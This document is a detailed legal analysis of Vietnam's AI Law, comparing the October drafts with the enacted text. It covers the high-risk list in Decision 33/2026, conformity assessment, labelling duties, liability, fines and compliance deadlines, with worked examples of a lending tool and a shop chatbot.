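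Two clauses are also narrower than the October bans. The drafts banned deliberate manipulation that took away people's autonomy and harmed them, whatever the method. Article 7 bans manipulation only if it uses fake elements or simulations of real people or events. A gambling app that predicts when each player is most tempted and sends a genuine bonus offer at that moment uses neither. The clause on vulnerable groups lists children, elderly people, disabled people, ethnic minorities and people with limited legal capacity or cognitive difficulties. It no longer lists people in difficult economic circumstances, although the word "including" may mean they are still covered.

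The ban on using AI to oppose the State is also gone. This probably changes little, since Vietnam's Penal Code already makes it a crime to produce or spread material against the State, and Article 7 covers the use of AI to commit crimes.

### Social scoring and face databases under the general clauses

Face databases lose little protection. The October bans applied only to unlawful collection, and Article 7 prohibits unlawful collection of any data for AI. Unlike the earlier ban, it also covers small databases, voice recordings and copyrighted text. If a company scrapes faces from social media to train a recognition system, the main question is whether it broke the personal data law, much as under the drafts.

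Social scoring is harder to fit under the general clauses. In the National Assembly's Vietnamese text, the first prohibited purpose is committing acts prohibited by *luật*, which normally means a statute passed by the Assembly. This clause therefore covers a scoring scheme only if some statute already prohibits what the scheme does. For example, if a company buys stolen phone records to score tenants, Article 7 applies because the data use is illegal.

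But suppose a city scores residents on traffic fines, using records it lawfully holds, and moves families with low scores down the waiting list for kindergarten places. The October drafts would have banned this as unfair treatment in an unrelated area of life. Under the AI Law, the families would have to argue that the city had misused AI to infringe their lawful rights. They could cite the principle of non-discrimination in Article 4, but the city could reply that nobody has a right to a particular place on the list. The system would probably be classified as high-risk, but that classification would not bar the city from using it.

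### Notification, reclassification and inspection

A provider notifying under Article 10 is not applying for a licence, because the article does not require it to wait for MOST's approval. For low-risk systems, the law only encourages publishing basic information.

A provider unsure of its system's risk tier may ask MOST for guidance, but Article 10 does not give the answer the legal force it would have had under the 10 October draft. If officials advise that a tutoring app is medium-risk and an inspector later decides it is high-risk, the article does not protect the provider.

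If a bank buys a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, then connects it to the lending system so that it can reject applications, Article 10 requires the bank and the provider to reclassify it together. The article does not cover cases where the provider refuses to help or has gone out of business. It also has no equivalent rule for risks created by the provider's own updates, unless the updated product counts as a new system.

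The law's rules on inspection after release are more specific than those in the 10 October draft, which provided for inspection of medium-risk systems but did not describe the method. However, the law does not specify how often the authorities should inspect systems in any tier.

### Notices and labels

Article 11 divides transparency between providers and deployers:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI.
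- Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images and video.
- Deployers must give clear notice when they publish AI-generated or AI-edited text, audio, images or video that could mislead people about whether events or people are real.
- Deployers must put an easily recognisable label on AI-made audio, images and video that imitate a real person's appearance or voice or recreate real events.

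Films and other creative works also need the label, but in a form that does not disrupt the work. A film with an AI-generated version of a dead actor could perhaps carry the label in the credits.

The October drafts had required machine-readable labels on text too. The law drops this requirement, even though the committee had supported labelling text. A company that uses AI to write product descriptions therefore does not have to mark them, and needs a notice only if they could mislead readers about real events or people.

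The drafts also exempted systems whose nature was obvious from the context, but Article 11 of the law allows exceptions to its rule on direct interaction only where other legal rules provide for them. According to Ninh Gia, the committee had suggested "invisible labels" for televisions, fridges and washing machines with built-in AI, to keep costs down. The law does not mention appliances, but the Government sets the form of notices and labels and could still adopt the idea.

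Nothing in Article 11 limits it to medium- and high-risk systems. An image generator that makes only cartoon animals may well be low-risk, but its provider still seems to have to put machine-readable marks on the images. The law is not entirely clear on this, because its lists of duties for high- and medium-risk systems refer to Article 11, but its list for low-risk systems does not.

### Duties for medium and low risk

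Besides transparency, Article 15 requires companies with medium-risk systems to answer questions from the authorities. During an inspection, or when there are signs of danger, a provider must explain the system's purpose, general operation, main input data and safety measures. The deployer must explain how it runs the system, controls risks, handles incidents and protects people's rights. Users must follow the rules on notices and labels.

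Providers and deployers of low-risk systems have to account for them only when there are signs that a system has broken the law or affected someone's lawful rights. Users may use these systems for any lawful purpose and are responsible for what they do with them.

Article 15 protects providers of medium-risk systems from having to reveal source code, detailed algorithms, model parameters or trade secrets, but has no equivalent sentence for low-risk systems. Other articles make the protection less certain. Article 28 requires companies under inspection to hand over technical files, logs and training data. Article 31 requires officials to keep source code and algorithms, among other material, confidential, which suggests that they may receive some.

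### Impact reports by state agencies

Article 27 requires a state agency to write an impact assessment if it operates a high-risk system, or any system with a significant impact on human rights, social equality or public interests. The assessment must describe the risks, the control measures and how humans can oversee the system and intervene. The agency must publish it, except for state secrets, business secrets and personal data.

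A city that uses AI to decide which welfare claims to investigate would need such a report, but a private insurer using similar software on its customers' claims would not. The agency is responsible for the accuracy of its report. The article does not require outside review or specify whether the report must be ready before the system goes live. Under the same article, officials remain responsible for their decisions, so a welfare officer could not blame the software for a wrongly stopped payment.

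### The October drafts and the law compared

| Subject | October drafts | AI Law | When it changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers | Four, with the top one banned | Three | After 21 November |
| Bans | Classes of system, including social scoring and unlawful face databases | Purposes and acts, with neither named | Named bans probably gone by 17 November; banned tier gone after 21 November |
| Registration or notification | Registration of high-risk systems | Notification of medium- and high-risk systems | By the November bill |
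| Impact assessment | 6 October: providers and deployers of high-risk systems; 10 October: state bodies | State agencies | 10 October draft |
| Right to explanation | Yes, for decisions by high-risk systems | No, only general public information | Possibly after 27 November |
| General-purpose models | Separate duties, stricter for systemic risk | No separate duties | Probably by 21 November |
| Research exemption | 6 October: non-market research only; 10 October: broader | None | Between 10 October and 10 December |
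| National AI Committee | Yes, chaired by the Prime Minister | No; MOST leads | Between 10 October and 10 December |

If a high-risk system rejects someone's loan application, that person can read a general description of how the system works, but the AI Law gives them no right to learn why it rejected their application. The November bill may still have included that right, since Viet Nam News listed "explanation responsibilities" among the bill's contents when it was debated on 27 November.

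The rules on general-purpose models probably disappeared earlier. According to VJST, the committee asked on 21 November for provisions to prevent risks from platform providers and foundation models, which it would have had little reason to do if the bill still had three detailed articles on them. The AI Law mentions general-purpose models only as technology for the State to develop and share. This could hurt smaller companies. Under the 10 October draft, a Hanoi start-up that built a medical tool on a foreign company's model could have expected technical documents from that company, unless the model was open-source. Under the law, the start-up must manage the tool's risks without being entitled to those documents.

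The National AI Committee would have settled disputes between ministries over their powers. The AI Law gives overall management to the Government, makes MOST the lead agency and requires the other ministries to coordinate with it. If MOST and the health ministry disagree about a diagnostic tool, the law does not name a body below the Government to settle the dispute.

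## High-risk systems since March 2026: the list, the checks and the deadlines

The AI Law took effect on 1 March 2026 without a list of high-risk systems. Article 13 left the list to the Prime Minister, and Article 9 left the details of classification to the Government. The Government released a draft decree for consultation on 9 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* (2026). Three days later, the software industry group BSA (2026) sent comments on that draft and on a draft of the list to MOST and the Ministry of Justice.

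The Government issued Decree 142/2026/ND-CP (Decree 142) on 30 April, and it took effect the next day. The Prime Minister issued the list on 30 June in *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which took effect on 15 August. A Prime Minister's decision ranks below a decree and cannot override Decree 142 or the law. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) incorrectly called the list a government decree.

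### Can an unlisted system be high-risk?

Article 9 of the law defines high risk by the harm a system could do and doesn't mention a list. Article 6 of Decree 142, as Nam Dương quotes it in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, counts only systems on the Prime Minister's list as high-risk. Unlisted systems are medium-risk if they meet the decree's criteria for that tier and low-risk otherwise.

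Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) concludes that only listed systems carry the high-risk duties. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) takes a looser view, that a system may be high-risk "based on various factors", such as its potential for significant harm. Article 2 of Decision 33 gives the looser view some support, because it sets two criteria for high-risk status, that the system could cause significant damage and that Decree 142 does not exclude it, and does not say the system must also be on the list.

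Tilleke & Gibbins' reading is probably right. Article 2 makes sense as an explanation of how the Prime Minister chose the entries, and Article 6 of the decree does not allow providers to add their own. Someone injured by an unlisted system could still argue that the Government had narrowed the statute, which outranks its decree. The Government could answer that Article 9 required it to work out the details.

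On this reading, the high-risk tier is much smaller than a reader of the law would expect. The healthcare entries cover only robots that operate on or treat patients, so software that looks for tumours in scans is not high-risk, even if many patients depend on it. Recruitment software has no entry. Software that runs the national power grid probably has none either, since the nearest entries cover power systems for aviation and urban utilities such as water supply and lighting.

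The authorities still have some power over unlisted systems. Article 12 of the law lets them order any system suspended or recalled after a serious incident. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), Decree 142 also requires providers to reclassify a system if an incident reveals a higher risk or the authorities demand it. But reclassification probably cannot make an unlisted system high-risk until the Prime Minister amends the list.

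The decree also excludes certain systems from the high and medium tiers. Tilleke & Gibbins mention internal-use systems, office tools, technical editing, some back-end processing, and AI for art, games and films. Classification applies to systems, and to models only when they are components of a particular system. A company that builds a tutoring app on a language model therefore has a system to classify, while a company that releases only the model does not.

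### The 46 systems

| Sector | Entries | Needing mandatory certification | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education | 3 | 0 | Exam marking that produces official results |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 4 | Stopping benefits automatically on suspicion of fraud |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 | Surgical robots |
| Banking | 2 | 0 | Lending decisions without a credit officer |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases |
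| Transport | 31 | 0 | Vehicles that drive without continuous supervision |

The certification figures are based on the column marks in the Decision's English translation. Twenty-five of the 31 transport entries deal specifically with aviation, and these make up more than half of the whole list. Airport baggage vehicles, runway debris detectors and refuelling instructions each have their own entry, while healthcare has only two entries in total. The number of entries reflects how each ministry divided up its sector more than where AI is most dangerous.

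Every entry has conditions, and most entries apply only if the system acts without human approval. An air traffic system that separates aircraft by itself is high-risk, but one that advises a controller who makes the decision is not. Operators can therefore easily get a system off the list by having a person approve its decisions. This lowers the risk if the person checks each decision properly, but a credit officer who has to approve 400 recommendations a day may approve them without reading them. Several entries require the approval to be "independent", but the Decision has no test for independence.

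Under the operating principles in Article 1 of the Decision, using AI does not change or transfer anyone's legal powers and responsibilities, and people must be able to supervise and control the system and intervene in it. The list also has entries for systems that act without approval. These are consistent with the principles only if "intervene" means being able to stop the system, rather than approving each action in advance.

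The list settles some cases that Article 9 left open. An essay-marking program is high-risk if its marks officially decide pupils' results within the national education system, however many schools use it. Other entries are vaguer. One covers systems that provide self-study content for the school curriculum from "uncontrolled data sources" on a large scale, but it does not define "large scale". This entry could include a homework chatbot that draws on the open internet.

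### Two routes through conformity assessment

Article 13 keeps the split between mandatory certification and self-assessment from MOST's 10 October draft, and the high-risk list shows which route applies to each system. On either route, the provider may not release the system without a positive result.

VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) describes the procedure in four steps. The provider classifies the system and prepares technical documents, completes the assessment, publishes the results on the national AI portal, and monitors the system in use. The provider must repeat the assessment after an incident or a significant change to the system's functions or data sources. Article 21 of the AI Law lets the authorities accept results from a controlled trial, and under Article 25, start-ups and smaller firms are to receive help with assessment costs.

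Six entries require outside certification:

- final decisions on who qualifies for ethnic policies, and which areas do
- automatic suspension or recovery of benefits on suspicion of fraud
- automatic allocation of budgets or support
- classification of people by ethnicity, belief or religion for administrative measures
- robots that treat patients on a doctor's orders without a professional confirming each adjustment
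- large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases.

State bodies would be the main users of all these systems except the robots, so mandatory certification is largely a check on the State's own use of AI. Under the entry on ethnicity and religion, an agency may sort residents by faith and inspect them on that basis if the system passes certification and no other law forbids it.

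No transport system needs outside certification under the AI Law, even one that clears aircraft for take-off, plausibly because aviation has its own certification rules. Two entries exclude older equipment that already has type certification. Elsewhere, it is less clear which systems need outside certification. A fully autonomous surgical robot, for example, could match both healthcare entries, one of which requires outside certification while the other allows self-assessment. The Decision does not specify which prevails, so the provider would be wise to get outside certification.

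### Duties under Article 14

Providers of high-risk systems must:

- maintain risk management and review it after significant changes or when new risks appear
- control the quality of training, testing and operating data, as far as their technical capacity allows
- keep technical files and logs
- design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene
- explain its purpose, operation, main input data and safeguards to the authorities
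- work with deployers and the authorities on inspections and repairs.

Deployers must use a high-risk system only for its classified purpose and within its scope, protect data, ensure that people can intervene, and account to the authorities for how they run it. Users must follow the operating instructions, not change the system's features without permission, and report incidents to the deployer.

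Unlike the 6 October draft, Article 14 makes the quality of training data the provider's responsibility alone.

Foreign providers whose systems need mandatory certification must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in Vietnam, not just a legal contact point. Only six entries on the list require certification, so few foreign companies should face this stricter rule. Tilleke & Gibbins noted in June that Decree 142 doesn't clarify how it applies to services supplied from abroad. A company that controls a hospital's robot from servers in Singapore, for example, would want to know whether an agent in Hanoi is enough.

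### Compensation and fines

Article 29 makes the deployer of a high-risk system liable even without a breach of the rules, unless the victim intentionally caused all the damage or the damage resulted from force majeure or an emergency. This is stricter than the October drafts, which also exempted anyone who had taken all the required precautions.

The deployer's right to reimbursement is subject to any agreement with the provider or developer, so a small clinic that buys a robot from a multinational may have waived that right. The law encourages insurance but does not require it.

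The high-risk list therefore also affects how victims can claim compensation. Under Article 29, a patient injured by a listed robot can claim from the hospital without proving that anyone broke a rule, but a patient harmed by unlisted diagnostic software must rely on ordinary civil law.

The AI Law left the Government to set fines. Decree 401/2026/NĐ-CP sets maximum fines in the digital technology industry of 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million (about US$7,600) for organisations, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). It applies from 22 December 2026. It is uncertain whether the decree covers breaches of the AI Law. Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) lists "penalties for AI violations" as a keyword, but the AI Law moved AI out of the digital technology statute. If the decree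 does apply, its maximum fine for organisations would be a minor expense for a large bank and a tenth of the 2 billion dong in the November bill, which also allowed fines based on revenue.

### The deadlines

Article 35 of the law gives systems that were in use before 1 March 2026 time to comply. Those in healthcare, education and finance have 18 months, until 1 September 2027. All others have 12 months, until 1 March 2027.

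Decision 33 keeps both dates for listed systems but applies them to all those in use before 15 August 2026. This helps providers that launched systems between March and August, who had no grace period under the law and no list to consult. Viet Nam News wrongly gave the cut-off as the date the Decision was issued, six weeks earlier.

Listed systems that start operating in the six months from 15 August 2026 must comply before 1 March 2027, whatever their sector. As a result, a bank that switched on a listed system on 20 August 2026 must comply six months earlier than a bank that did so on 10 August, which has until the end of August 2027.

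The six-month rule also seems to let providers release a system first and assess it later, although Article 13 requires the assessment before release. Since the law outranks the Decision, a cautious provider would assess the system first. During any of these periods, the authorities can suspend a system that could cause serious damage.

### A lending tool and a chatbot

An automated lending tool is on the high-risk list only if it meets three conditions: it makes the final decision to approve or reject credit, the bank grants or pays out loans on that decision without independent approval by a credit officer, and the loan reaches a threshold set by the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank.

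These conditions leave out many borrowers, and the list seems better suited to protecting banks from bad loans than to protecting applicants from unfair refusals. A phone app that makes thousands of very small loans could fall below the threshold, even though its customers may be the people a wrongful refusal would hurt most. A tool that rejects applicants automatically but sends every approval to a credit officer arguably falls outside the list too, because the second condition covers only the granting of loans.

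If the tool meets all three conditions, the process is as follows:

1. The software company classifies the tool as high-risk and compiles a dossier on its purpose, setting, affected users, main input data and risk controls. It need not disclose source code or raw training data. If it already has an impact assessment under personal data law, it may use that instead or build it into the dossier.
2. It assesses the tool itself or hires an assessor, since banking systems do not need mandatory certification.
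3. It notifies MOST through the portal, by filling in a form or sending the data automatically. The portal is meant to issue an identification code and a confirmation without an official's approval.
4. It publishes the assessment results on the portal, and the bank starts using the tool and monitoring it.
5. If a serious incident occurs, the company and the bank must send a preliminary report within 72 hours in urgent cases or five working days in others, and a follow-up within 15 days.

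The bank may have further rules to follow. Dân trí's *Ứng dụng AI trong ngân hàng sẽ được phân theo 3 mức* (2026) reported in August that the State Bank had proposed its own three risk levels for AI in banking.

A chatbot that answers customers' questions for an online shop is not on the list, so it is medium-risk if customers could mistake it for a person and be misled. The safer course is to classify it as medium-risk, compile a dossier and notify MOST. A provider could argue that the chatbot is low-risk because Article 11 already requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, and one that does so properly confuses nobody. But that reading would leave the medium tier mainly for chatbots that break the rules, which can't be the intention. The chatbot needs no conformity assessment, but the incident deadlines still apply because they cover all AI systems.

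| Start of use | Listed lending tool | Shop's medium-risk chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1 March 2026 | Comply before 1 September 2027 | Comply by 1 March 2027 |
| 1 March to 14 August 2026 | Comply before 1 September 2027 | Comply before release |
| The six months from 15 August 2026 | Comply before 1 March 2027 | Comply before release |
| Later | Comply before release | Comply before release |

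A bank's chatbot that was running before March 2026 should have until 1 September 2027 to comply, because it belongs to the finance sector. The deadline for labelling is less certain. VCI Legal wrote that the decree's labelling duties applied from 1 May 2026 with no grace period, but Article 35 of the law appears to give older systems more time for all their duties. Adding a notice that the customer is talking to a machine costs very little, so the bank has little reason to wait.

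### The portal, the assessors and the criteria

Much of this procedure depends on a portal that was late. VCI Legal reported on 12 May that the portal was still in preparation. On 5 June, more than a month after Decree 142 took effect, Tilleke & Gibbins wrote that it had not launched. The decree has transitional provisions for the period before the portal launches, but MOST had announced no formal alternative for submitting files. A provider releasing a chatbot that week was legally required to notify MOST but had no working channel. The best it could do was complete its dossier and keep proof of the date.

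The shortage of assessors could be more serious. VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations were licensed to assess AI systems and advised providers to be careful about releasing high-risk systems. Tilleke & Gibbins added that guidance on assessment methods was still to come. Providers can assess most listed systems themselves, but without agreed methods, two providers may test similar products very differently. Systems under the six entries that require an outside body cannot be self-assessed, and neither the law nor the Decision makes an exception if no such body is available. For five of the six entries, existing systems must comply before 1 March 2027.

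MOST has answered some of the doubts about classification. It plans an electronic tool, which Index.vn describes as advisory and optional, to help providers classify their systems. In March, Lao Dong reported that Tran Van Son, deputy director of MOST's digital technology institute, sees the law as an initial framework that sets requirements for each group of systems based on risk. The list has since made self-classification easier to check, because an inspector can compare a system with a written entry instead of debating what counts as "significant harm".

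It has also moved part of the uncertainty into other rules. Both banking entries depend on amounts that the State Bank sets, one for high-value transactions and one for loans. A provider needs those figures to finish classifying its product, and Decree 142 makes the provider legally responsible for classifying it correctly.
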